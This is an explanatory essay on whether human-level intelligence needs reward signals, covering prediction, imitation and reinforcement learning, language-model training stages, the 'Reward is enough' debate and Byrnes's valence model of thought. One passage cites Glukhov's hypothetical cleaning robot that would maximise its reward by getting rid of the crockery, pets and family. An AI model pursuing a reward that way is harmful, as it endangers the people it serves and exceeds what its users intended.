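# Whether human-level thinking needs reward signals, and what AI that learns without them would be like

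## Reward, prediction and imitation as ways of learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward over time. A reward here is a number that measures how good an outcome was but doesn't show what the right action would have been. Psychologists and neuroscientists use closely related ideas to explain how animals learn, and AI companies use RL in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

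Researchers disagree about how much intelligence depends on reward. Some hold that reward makes intelligence possible, and that people keep or drop each thought according to its expected reward. Others think a system can get most or all of the same competence by learning to predict the world, or by copying people who already have it. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "need" means. A mind might need reward to learn, to function, or only at some point in its ancestry, and people often switch between these meanings when they argue.

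### What the learner gets to see

In self-supervised learning, the learner guesses a hidden or future part of some data and then sees that part. For example, it might read "The capital of Italy is", guess the next word, and then see that the word is "Rome". Nobody has to label anything, because any text, video or log of a robot's sensors already contains the answers.

In imitative learning, the learner tries to produce the output that a demonstrator, usually a human, would produce in the same context, and the learning signal is what the demonstrator actually did. Prediction doesn't always lead to imitation. Most people can predict what a rude neighbour will say without saying it themselves. Training a language model on human text is both predictive and imitative learning, because the software outputs the model's prediction of the next word as the model's own text. Steven Byrnes, a researcher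 who works on the safety of brain-like AI, emphasises this in *Foom & Doom 2*, where he describes the training as turning observations into behaviour almost by magic.

When the same learner gets only rewards, answering "Milan" earns it a 0. From that it can't learn that the answer was "Rome", or even that "Milan" was a better guess than "Tuesday". It has to try something else, which is why RL always involves some exploration, and why an RL system faces a trade-off between repeating what has worked and testing what might work better. Delayed rewards make learning harder. A chess player who loses after forty moves gets one bad result, which doesn't show which move lost the game.

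### Why a prediction loss is not a reward

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, set out the two objectives side by side. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of a text. Next-token prediction adjusts the model so as to

maximise the sum, over all texts in the collection and all positions t, of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

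that is, the log-probability the model gave to each token that really came next, given those before it. RL adjusts the model so as to

maximise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, over sequences that the model itself produces,

where rₜ is the reward at step t. (Many RL systems also discount later rewards, so that a reward counts for less the further off it is.) The formulas look alike, both being sums to push upwards. The difference lies in where the sequences come from. In the prediction objective they come from a fixed collection that exists before training starts, which Han and colleagues call passive data. In the RL objective they come from the model's own attempts, so the data change as the model changes.

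Engineers usually train a model to minimize the negative log-probability of the correct token, which they call the loss. If the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69. Each update directly raises the probability of "Rome" and lowers the combined probability of the other tokens, even if the model would never have produced "Rome" on its own. By contrast, a reward of 0 for "Milan" can at most make "Milan" less likely.

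Prediction can be described as a special case of RL by calling the log-probability a reward, but the two still give the learner different amounts of information. A teacher who has the correct answers can always turn them into grades, while a pupil who has only grades can find a correct answer only by trying answers until one scores. This is easy when there are two possible answers, because a "wrong" grade reveals the right one. It is much harder with language. Han and colleagues put the vocabulary of natural language at roughly 40,000 tokens and judge RL from scratch infeasible for that reason. An untrained model guessing at random would hit a given one-token answer once in 40,000 tries on average, and a given two-token answer once in 1.6 billion.

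Reward also typically gives a model less information than prediction does. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel points out that a language model rewarded only for its final outcome learns on the order of one bit per episode, though the episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and it averages about 0.011 bits if the model passes only once in a thousand attempts. Next-token prediction gives the model something to learn from at every token. The few bits from reward can still be important, since one bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than a thousand about its punctuation.

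The "right answer" in a prediction loss is whatever the author wrote, even if it is false. If a web page gives the capital of Italy as Milan, the loss pushes the model towards Milan. The text may also leave out what the learner most needs. Han and colleagues illustrate this with multiplication. A page that contains "5 × 7 = 35" gives the result but not the working, such as adding sevens together, so a model may memorise the product without learning the method. A reward for a correct product provides even less information, but it leaves the model free to find a method that no page spelled out.

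### Learning what to expect

Most RL systems learn before a game ends by using a value function, also called a critic, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, a plan or a thought. A reward, by contrast, grades what has just happened. In chess, sacrificing a queen brings no immediate reward but can have a high value if checkmate tends to follow.

The value function learns from the reward prediction error: the reward that came, plus what the system now expects, minus what it expected before. In symbols, with V for the estimate, s for the old situation, s′ for the new one, r for the reward and γ for the discount on the future,

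error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = V(s) + α × error,

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Say the system expected 0.2, received a reward of 1, and can expect nothing afterwards because the episode is over. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises by 0.08, to 0.28. If the same thing happens again the error is only 0.72 and the estimate goes to 0.352. After twenty such repetitions in all it stands at about 0.90, and the reward, now nearly expected, teaches almost nothing. Had the reward failed to come on the second occasion, the error would have been −0.28 and the estimate would have slipped back to 0.252.

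The "what it now expects" term lets the system pass value from later situations to earlier ones. Suppose an earlier situation always leads to this one, never brings a reward itself, and has an initial estimate of 0. When the system moves from there into the situation now worth 0.28, the error is 0 + 0.28 − 0 (leaving out the discount). The earlier estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 0.028, although no reward has arrived. Over many episodes, the value of a win spreads back to the moves that led to it. This error also interests neuroscientists because the activity of dopamine neurons resembles it.

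This is a form of prediction. A critic makes a forecast, compares it with what happened, and corrects itself, much as a language model does with the next word during training. Learning from reward and learning from prediction are therefore less distinct than the slogans on either side suggest. The critic differs from a language model in that it predicts future reward, and the rest of the system uses its forecasts to choose actions.

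### Actor, critic and world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often given an action. Where an RL agent uses one to try out actions before taking them, researchers speak of model-based RL. (Usage is loose. Some writers stretch "reinforcement learning" to cover nearly all of AI, while others would leave model-based methods out of it altogether.)

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent with three separate neural networks. The world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, the critic estimates how valuable each outcome is, and the actor chooses the actions. The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences that start from a remembered situation. The actor proposes actions, the world model predicts the consequences, and the critic scores them. These sequences last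 only sixteen steps, so the critic's estimate at the end has to account for all later rewards. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step, so one a thousand steps away still counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data.

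Most of the world model's training is self-supervised, since it learns to reconstruct what the agent senses and to predict what comes next. Only one component of the model predicts rewards. When the agent acts in the game, it draws each action directly from the actor, without looking ahead. The imagining and the critic's scoring happen only during training, so deleting the critic afterwards would not change how the agent plays.

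### How a language model gets its training

Language models are trained on these signals in a fairly standard order, starting with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained with rewards. Base models are awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model continues a text instead of answering it, so it may follow a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is what usually comes next in a quiz.

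Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, which is still learning by imitation. According to a primer from PyTorch, the machine-learning software project, the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the model learns to predict only the answer and takes the question as given.

Developers introduce reward into language model training through RL from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. After training the language model on instruction examples, developers train a separate reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the language model then learns through RL to produce answers with high scores. The reward is a learned estimate of human approval, including any errors in that estimate. Some methods save compute by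 skipping the reward model and training directly on the pairs. These are usually classed as RLHF, but they are closer to imitation than that label suggests.

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and the reward comes from a program that checks whether the answer matches or the code runs, rather than from a guess. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the major new stage of 2025 and said that models trained with it learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back and forth over them (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) likewise puts RLHF at the centre of development in 2022 and RLVR in 2025, and adds that pretraining remains the foundation for everything else. Because pretraining comes first, it is hard to tell where a finished model's ability to solve a problem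 comes from. It may come from prediction, from reward, or from reward making reliable what the model had already learned through prediction.

### Three questions inside one

A base model trained only on text by human authors does not need reward to learn. Every adjustment to the model comes from a prediction loss, and no one grades its outputs.

If the question is about operation, meaning how the system chooses what to think or write next, the answer again seems to be no. The software draws a token from the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, with no critic comparing the candidates. But human writing often shows people weighing an idea and rejecting it, and a network that predicts such writing well may have to compute something that works like an evaluation. Finding out whether it does would take experiments on the network, because it could do this without a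 separate critic.

The text that language models learn from contains no reward signal, but reward helped shape it. The people who wrote it learned to speak and reason while rewards of many kinds acted on them. They cut sentences they disliked and published the proofs that worked, so the text carries the results of that selection. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes contrasts two explanations for why an AI produces an output that forms part of a skilful plan. For a language model, he says, 99% of the explanation is that humans would produce that output in similar circumstances. For an AI built like a brain, the explanation is that the AI wants to carry out the plan, and that desire comes from its own past and present rewards.

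One person can cite the base model as proof that intelligence doesn't need reward, and another can cite it as intelligence that depends on the rewards other people learned from, without either getting a fact wrong. Other systems differ in how they learn and how they choose actions. DreamerV3 needed reward to learn but doesn't use it to choose actions afterwards, and it had no human examples to learn from. An old-fashioned chess program with a hand-written scoring rule doesn't learn, but it scores possible outcomes before every move.

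The question of whether a system has reward somewhere in its history becomes trivial if read broadly enough. Natural selection acts on whole organisms according to how many of their offspring survive, without giving them examples of what they should have done, which is at least close to a reward. Evolution produced people and people built computers, so on this reading the answer is yes for every machine, whatever its design. A narrower, more useful question is whether the training data would have contained the competence if its authors had lacked rewards. For human text, the answer is plausibly no. Records of the weather or of the planets' motions have no authors, so a system that learned from those alone would depend on no one's rewards except its builders'.

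Companies also train models to imitate transcripts from other models that learned with RLVR. The new model learns by ordinary next-token prediction and receives no reward, but the habits of reasoning it copies were learned through RL. The term "reward-free system" is therefore useful only if the writer specifies whether reward is missing from the model's learning, its operation, the origin of its data, or some combination of these.

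## The view that maximising reward is what produces intelligence

The best-known argument for putting reward at the centre of intelligence is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), written by four researchers then at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They propose that all the abilities people associate with intelligence serve to maximise reward. Researchers had often given each ability its own goal, such as labelling objects for vision or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues think one simple reward could replace all these goals if the world is complicated enough, because an agent can't get much reward in such a world without perceiving, remembering, planning and dealing with others. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, have since developed the idea further.

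### How hunger could make a squirrel clever

Their main example is a squirrel whose only reward is being less hungry. Even if nuts lie on the ground all year, the squirrel has to know what nuts are, tell good ones from bad ones by sight, and control its paws on branches and wet leaves. If nuts run out in winter, the squirrel that does best over the year has to store them in autumn, which means planning where to put them and remembering where they are. If other squirrels steal, the best-fed squirrel is one that can also bluff them about where its stores are, which Silver and colleagues count as social intelligence. The squirrel is never rewarded for seeing, planning, remembering or bluffing, but it needs these abilities because hunger is harder to avoid without them.

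"Reward is Enough" also describes a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which would have to follow conversations to predict the next mess and persuade children to make less of it. The paper argues that the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that earned one point for every round pebble it collected might need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company.

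The reasoning is that getting a lot of reward in this environment requires a certain ability, so any agent that gets a lot of reward must have it. That is valid, but which abilities an agent needs depends mostly on the environment. The same hungry squirrel in a cage with a full feeder would need almost none of these abilities. The reasoning also doesn't explain how an agent comes to get a lot of reward. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that a powerful enough agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would in practice become generally intelligent. They give no guarantee of how much experience this would take. Their evidence comes from board games, Atari games and robot arms, and they accept that these are far narrower than the world an animal lives in.

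### Which goals a reward can express

This thesis differs from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which says that having a goal always amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The reward hypothesis is about which goals can be expressed as a reward, whereas "reward is enough" is about which abilities an agent develops by pursuing one. Either could be false while the other is true. Hunger might make squirrels clever even if no reward could express a duty to be fair, and agents might fail to learn much by pursuing rewards even if rewards could express every goal.

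Researchers have since worked out fairly exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who maximises whatever reward she sets. Alice has to use a Markov reward, the standard kind in RL, which depends only on the current situation and action. She can define her task as a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave or a ranking of sequences of events. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these kinds includes some tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

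One counterexample needs only two situations and two actions. Bob walks through two rooms and switches on either a red or a blue lamp in each, and Alice wants the colours to differ. Let the rewards be a for red and b for blue in the first room, and c for red and d for blue in the second. The acceptable totals are a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones are a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones. If Alice sets the rewards so that the two acceptable totals are equal and neither unacceptable total is higher, all four totals must be equal.

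Alice can fix this by letting Bob's situation in the second room include a record of the lamp he lit in the first. But when Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, nearly every setting included some tasks that no Markov reward could express. They also found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. However, they give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment whenever one exists.

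Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the ranking puts one above the other or counts them as equal.
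- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if an apple beats a banana, then a coin toss for an apple or chocolate beats the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

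The first four are the conditions that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave for describing preferences with a utility function, u. They already yield a reward of sorts, since one can define the reward for each event as the change in u that it brings. But working out that reward may take a complete memory of the past. The fifth condition removes the need for one, because the value of a step t followed by a history h becomes

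u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The lamp task violates the fifth condition. In the second room, Alice prefers blue to red after a red lamp, and red to blue after a blue one. Multiplying a gap by a non-negative factor can't cause this reversal.

Whether the reward hypothesis is true therefore depends on whether all genuine goals meet the five conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) have doubts about completeness. Someone may think that happiness and justice have no common measure, which is different from thinking they are equally good. A reward function cannot express that view. Abel and his colleagues would keep reward but stay open to other ways of describing goals. Their doubts don't affect the squirrel example, because avoiding hunger is easy to write as a reward.

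### Several goals and one number

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that the limits of a single number weaken the wider thesis that maximising reward produces intelligence. Intelligent agents have to balance conflicting goals, such as eating and avoiding pain. Silver and colleagues said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of goals, but weighted sums miss some sensible compromises.

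Suppose a driverless taxi has three routes, each scored out of ten for safety and speed. Route A gets 10 and 0, route B gets 0 and 10, and route C gets 4 and 4. With a weight of w on safety and 1 − w on speed, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 4 whatever the weight. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so C never has the highest score, though many passengers would choose it. Tossing a coin between A and B would average 5 for both safety and speed, but every trip would be either dangerous or very slow.

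Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies built from several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, this rules out giving one goal strict priority over another, or judging a policy by whichever goal it serves worst. They also show that Markov rewards can't express most forms of caution, such as preferring a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Such rewards usually can't express an instruction like "always be able to get back to the start" either, which depends on what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

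A defender of single rewards can argue that the taxi will choose route C if it keeps track of both marks and receives the lower one as its reward at the end of the trip. The problem was therefore the weighted sum, and a different single number fixes it. Bowling and colleagues also point out that any goal a Markov reward can't express must break at least one of their conditions, and a defender can say that a goal which breaks the conditions of rational preference is confused. I doubt this will persuade anyone who puts safety strictly before speed, because that preference breaks continuity but doesn't seem confused.

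Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have no single reward, since the relative value of food and water changes with hunger and thirst. This argument is weaker, because a single reward can depend on the state of the body and be larger for food when the stomach is empty. Silver and colleagues already count the body as part of the agent's environment.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single numerical reward is not enough and that agents should have several. They accept that maximising a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and at least simple language. Even if their objection is right, it doesn't support the view that intelligence is possible without any reward.

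### Whether the thesis says anything

If every behaviour maximises some reward, it is uninformative to say that intelligent behaviour does. The premise is close to true. Skalse and Abate prove that for any fixed rule that names one action for each situation, some Markov reward makes the rule optimal. A reward of 1 for following the rule and 0 for anything else is enough. In the same way, a stone on a hillside maximises a reward for lying still. (Alice could easily have rewarded red-then-blue on its own. She had trouble because she wanted to allow both orders and nothing else.)

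Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, calls the thesis circular in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them, then "maximising reward produces intelligence" only repeats the definition. Roitblat compares the thesis to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory of language, and recalls the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on that theory. When someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that the person was rewarded in the past for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. But his theory could explain the response just as easily if the person had said "hideous" or suggested lunch.

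In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) finds the same fault in economics. The typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing or even lose slightly, and the typical criminal would probably earn more over a lifetime from legal work. Counting a sense of calling or fulfilment as a reward can save the theory, but then no one can say what these people are maximising, or how they could know that they are maximising it.

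Silver and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that a reward designed to induce a behaviour can induce any behaviour, but they make the much stronger claim that abilities will appear under rewards that don't mention them. An experiment could show this claim to be false, because the experimenter can fix the reward in advance, at one point per pebble, and see whether the agent ever learns about tides. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, passed a small version of this test when it discovered new openings with a reward based only on wins and losses. The reply works less well for people and animals, because nobody specified their rewards in advance. A theorist who infers the reward from the behaviour has the same problem as Skinner did with the painting, unless brain measurements can identify the reward independently.

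### Where the options come from

Roitblat's second, independent objection is that reward can select among the actions an agent already tries but can't create new ones. A mouse dropped into a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however much that would help. Before AlphaZero began learning, its designers gave it the rules, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them.

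Silver and colleagues allow for some built-in knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything, so evolution has to supply that knowledge, as designers do for machines. But this means that reward during one lifetime isn't enough by itself. Han and colleagues' judgement that learning language through RL from scratch is infeasible supports the same conclusion. The objection is right that reward alone isn't enough to build intelligence, but it leaves open whether reward is necessary.

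Glukhov thinks human designers must supply the limits on behaviour as well. A robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean would do best by getting rid of the crockery, the pets and the family, and nobody would want it to learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone building such a robot. But a robot that emptied the house would not be stupid, so the example shows only that reward may not be enough for good behaviour, which is different from intelligence.

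According to Roitblat, a general intelligence would have to invent its own ways of representing problems, and so far people do that for AI systems. Sutton has been working on a design called OaK (short for "Options and Knowledge", according to the blogger galtay) in which the agent would do this itself. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's summary of a talk on the design, describes a model-based RL agent in which every part keeps learning. To form new abstractions, the agent constructs a feature, sets itself the subtask of achieving it, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with the model.

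A robot that can tell open doors from closed ones could set itself the subtask of opening a door, and learn to walk up and turn the handle until the door opens. It could then learn that this takes about ten seconds and leaves it facing an open doorway. With that knowledge, it could plan a trip across a building door by door, without working out every movement of its joints. Features built on earlier ones would give it ever larger actions to choose between, which is the kind of variety that Roitblat thinks reward can't supply. OaK answers this objection only in theory, because Sutton's summary offers an outline and a vision of superintelligence but no trained agent.

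An agent like this has to work on features and subtasks long before they bring it any reward. One solution is to make learning itself rewarding. Silver and colleagues suggest that people and animals learn by maximising an inner reward that differs from reproductive success but serves it, and Vamplew and colleagues note that artificial agents can generate their own rewards to drive exploration. For example, a reward for finding something out would give a young animal a reason to play with a nut it isn't hungry enough to eat.

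### From human data to experience

Silver and Sutton extended their case in a 2025 essay about "the era of experience". TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* summarises their history of AI in three eras: AlphaGo belonged to an era of simulation, GPT-3 opened an era of human data, and AlphaProof began the era of experience in 2024. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning with a formal proof checker. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from one long stream of experience instead of short exchanges, and to act in the world as well as converse.

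They also want rewards to come from what happens in the world, not from people's advance judgement of a plan. For an agent that advises a farmer, the reward might be the size of the harvest, whereas RLHF would use a rater's opinion of the advice. In 2021 Silver and colleagues had accepted human feedback as one more kind of reward. Preferring real-world outcomes makes sense if the aim is to go beyond human knowledge, because a rater won't reward a good idea that they mistake for a bad one.

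Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2026 Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sutton said current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* traces Oak Lab's approach to what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any model to learn in advance, so an agent must keep learning while it works. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

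Sutton still has a low opinion of language models. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he describes having a goal as a central part of the mind and puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, though the fraction is a figure of speech, not a measurement. His June 2026 argument is more substantial. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he argues that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate what it produces, and so can't make real discoveries. That may be fair to a model trained only to imitate, but it is less fair to models trained with RLVR, which learn from the kind of outside check that Sutton finds missing.

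### Enough or essential

Sutton and Silver could be right that reward is enough for intelligence even if there are other ways to produce it. In the same way, a train is enough to get from London to Paris, but it isn't necessary, because you can also fly.

Silver and colleagues argue briefly against the alternatives to reward maximisation. They say prediction can help an agent understand its experience but doesn't tell it what to do, so prediction alone can't be enough for intelligence that pursues goals. Imitation does produce actions, and they concede that one might imagine all human abilities emerging from enough human data. But they object that an imitator may stay within what people already do, and wouldn't know what to do with goals or surroundings that no person has had. They point out that a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build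 a nut harvester.

The paper's case that reward is "essential" is therefore narrower than its title suggests, and mainly concerns discovery and goals that people don't have. It leaves open, if only as a hypothetical, that an AI could reach human-level thinking by imitating people. Its point about prediction also doesn't apply to a language model, whose predictions serve as its actions.

Bowling and colleagues suggest in a footnote that RL might be necessary after all, because a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward, at least implicitly. But a system can do this implicitly without using a reward signal, and whether it needs one is most of what is in dispute. A chess player who had memorised a perfect book of moves would win as often as possible, with no reward signal while learning the book or while playing from it. The footnote's argument is about behaviour,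 and doesn't show that anything in the player's head computes a reward.

Of the critics, Glukhov comes closest to challenging the claim that reward is "essential". He argues that when people can't work out what an action will bring them, they rely on habits, social norms and rules of thumb. If that is right, much intelligent behaviour happens without anyone estimating a reward at the time. But people may still have learned those habits through reward, much as DreamerV3 plays without using the critic network that helped train it.

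## The view that each thought is kept or dropped by its expected reward

DreamerV3 needs its critic only during training. Steven Byrnes thinks people use their own critic all the time, because the brain chooses the next thought much as it chooses the next action. If he is right, human thinking depends on reward while it is happening, as well as during learning.

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of a person who thinks "I could open the window right now". Sometimes the person gets up and opens it, and sometimes the thought fades. Byrnes proposes that one brain signal, which he calls valence, determines which happens. When valence is positive, the thought stays active and grows stronger, and any movement it includes is likely to follow. When valence is negative, another thought replaces it, partly at random. Over time, thoughts that keep getting negative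 valence stop occurring.

Byrnes compares this to how some bacteria swim. They tend to keep going straight while conditions improve and to turn in a random direction when conditions get worse, which on average takes them somewhere better. He guesses that human valence descends from a similar signal in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

### The brain as actor and critic

In RL terms, Byrnes describes the brain as a model-based agent with an actor and a critic. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is both the actor and the world model, and proposes thoughts. The critic is mainly in the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes thinks are wired mostly by the genes, then produce the valence. They can pass on the critic's estimate or override it in response to pain, hunger or the sight of a snake.

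Valence is therefore partly reward and partly value. A burn produces negative valence immediately, but the idea of walking to a shop for sweets can have positive valence before the walk brings any reward.

Byrnes attaches valence to thoughts, not to activities. Someone thinking of their New Year's resolution may find the thought of going to the gym appealing, then find it unappealing a minute later when they remember the noise and the smell. Valence also differs from pleasure. Someone who feels cold may climb the stairs for a sweater without enjoying the climb, because their thought is "I'm getting a sweater", which includes the warmth to come.

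### Trying to open a coconut

Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, describes someone who wants to eat a coconut but doesn't know how to open it. The person keeps the end of a plan in mind, "and then the coconut is open", and looks for a beginning that could plausibly lead there. Byrnes assumes that a thought's valence is roughly the sum of its parts' valences, so the attractive ending raises the valence of every idea the person tries, which keeps the search going.

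The search might run as follows, using invented numbers. An open coconut is worth +5. Punching the coconut would hurt, which counts for −8, so that thought totals −3 and is dropped. The effort of sawing it counts for only −1, so that thought totals +4 and lasts long enough for the person to wonder where the saw is and remember lending it to a neighbour. The plan no longer ends with an open coconut, so it loses the +5, the total falls to −1 and the person gives up on the saw. Throwing the coconut onto the patio also starts at +4, but then the person pictures the coconut water running away between the stones, which counts for −6 and lowers the total to −2.

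Byrnes thinks the brain can sometimes replace the bad part of a thought and keep the rest. Here the person might return to the patio idea, but with the coconut inside a clean bag. The bag saves the water but adds another −1 for effort. The total is now +3, so the person gets up to look for a bag.

A rejected idea doesn't have to feel especially bad. Someone solving an equation might consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help and try something else. Byrnes counts the rejected idea as having negative valence, even though it is hardly unpleasant.

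Adding up valences also predicts that an engineer looking for flaws in her own design will tend to stop early. She has to keep "and then it fails" in mind, and that thought lowers the valence of every idea in the search. Byrnes thinks this is why organisations often give the job to a separate team, whose members want the plan to fail.

### Why options have to take turns

In one common account of decision-making, the brain compares options side by side. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate brain regions for chasing prey, fleeing and clinging to a rock send signals to the striatum. The striatum blocks every action by default and releases the one with the strongest signal. Byrnes accepts that something like this happens while a thought is forming.

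He doesn't think two fully formed thoughts can compete in this way. "I'll go to the gym" and "I'll go to the café" are each patterns of activity across much of the cortex, and they need many of the same neurons to do different things. The two patterns would interfere with each other, so a person has to think of the gym and the café one at a time.

Byrnes imagines a fish that is swimming left towards its cave when it notices the way to a reef on its right, where it often feeds. The thought of going right briefly replaces the thought of the cave. If the new thought seems better, it persists and the fish turns. Otherwise it fades, the earlier thought returns, and the fish keeps swimming left, perhaps after a slight twitch. Byrnes relies mostly on introspection, but he also cites recordings from rats that seem to imagine each route in turn at a fork in a maze.

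If a person can consider only one complex option at a time, something must determine how long each one stays in mind before the next has occurred to them. Picking the highest score from a finished list wouldn't be enough. Valence would therefore affect thinking itself as well as the final choice.

### Where reward has to stop

In Byrnes's model, reward determines what people want, do and pay attention to, but their beliefs come from prediction. If reward determined beliefs too, someone might spend all day opening an empty wallet and expecting to find it full of cash. Instead, when the person looks and sees no cash, their world model changes, however disappointing that is.

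Byrnes explains the need for this division in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), a blog post that shares its title with Glukhov's article. He imagines a camper called Ned whose entire brain learns to avoid bad outcomes. Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen to camp there again, which is useful. But he is also less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound, and less likely to recognise the next spider as a spider.

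Byrnes therefore disagrees with Silver and colleagues if they mean that a single reward trains the whole brain within one lifetime. They might reply that a brain that also learns by prediction is just a more sophisticated RL system. Byrnes would mostly agree, but he doesn't think their paper conveys that.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a similar point about seeing lions in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Some of his readers objected that a reward learner with enough foresight would learn to see lions, because seeing a lion is unpleasant but failing to see one is much worse. Alexander replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow always feels good, a red one always feels bad, and misreading an arrow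 never leads to a later penalty. The investor still doesn't start seeing red arrows as green.

Alexander concedes that reward might train vision in some general way, so that an investor who misread arrows would see everything else badly too. But he points out that the prospect of later rewards often fails to stop dieters from eating brownies, while people reliably see lions as lions. That difference is hard to explain if the same kind of learning governs both.

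### Inherited rewards and new ideas

A theory that puts the source of reward in the hypothalamus and brainstem has to explain how these regions can respond to ideas that aren't encoded in genes. For example, someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, discusses Byrnes's solution in an article for Asterisk.

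Byrnes proposes that the critic is one of hundreds or thousands of small circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one inborn response, such as crying or goosebumps, from the activity of the cortex. Laughter may begin as a response to slight danger in a safe setting, as when a parent tickles a baby. A circuit that learns which patterns in the cortex come before laughter could respond years later to a joke. The hypothalamus would receive only the prediction that laughter is appropriate, so it wouldn't need to process the joke's meaning.

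In 2016, Marblestone proposed that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. A reward for survival or reproduction alone would come too late for an animal to learn from it. Animals therefore inherit rewards for more immediate things, such as food, warmth, play and company, and these rewards differ between species. Silver and colleagues explained nut-storing by hunger alone, but Marblestone thinks squirrels learn to bury nuts because inherited signals direct them to acorns. In human babies, he thinks, the inherited signals direct them to faces and voices.

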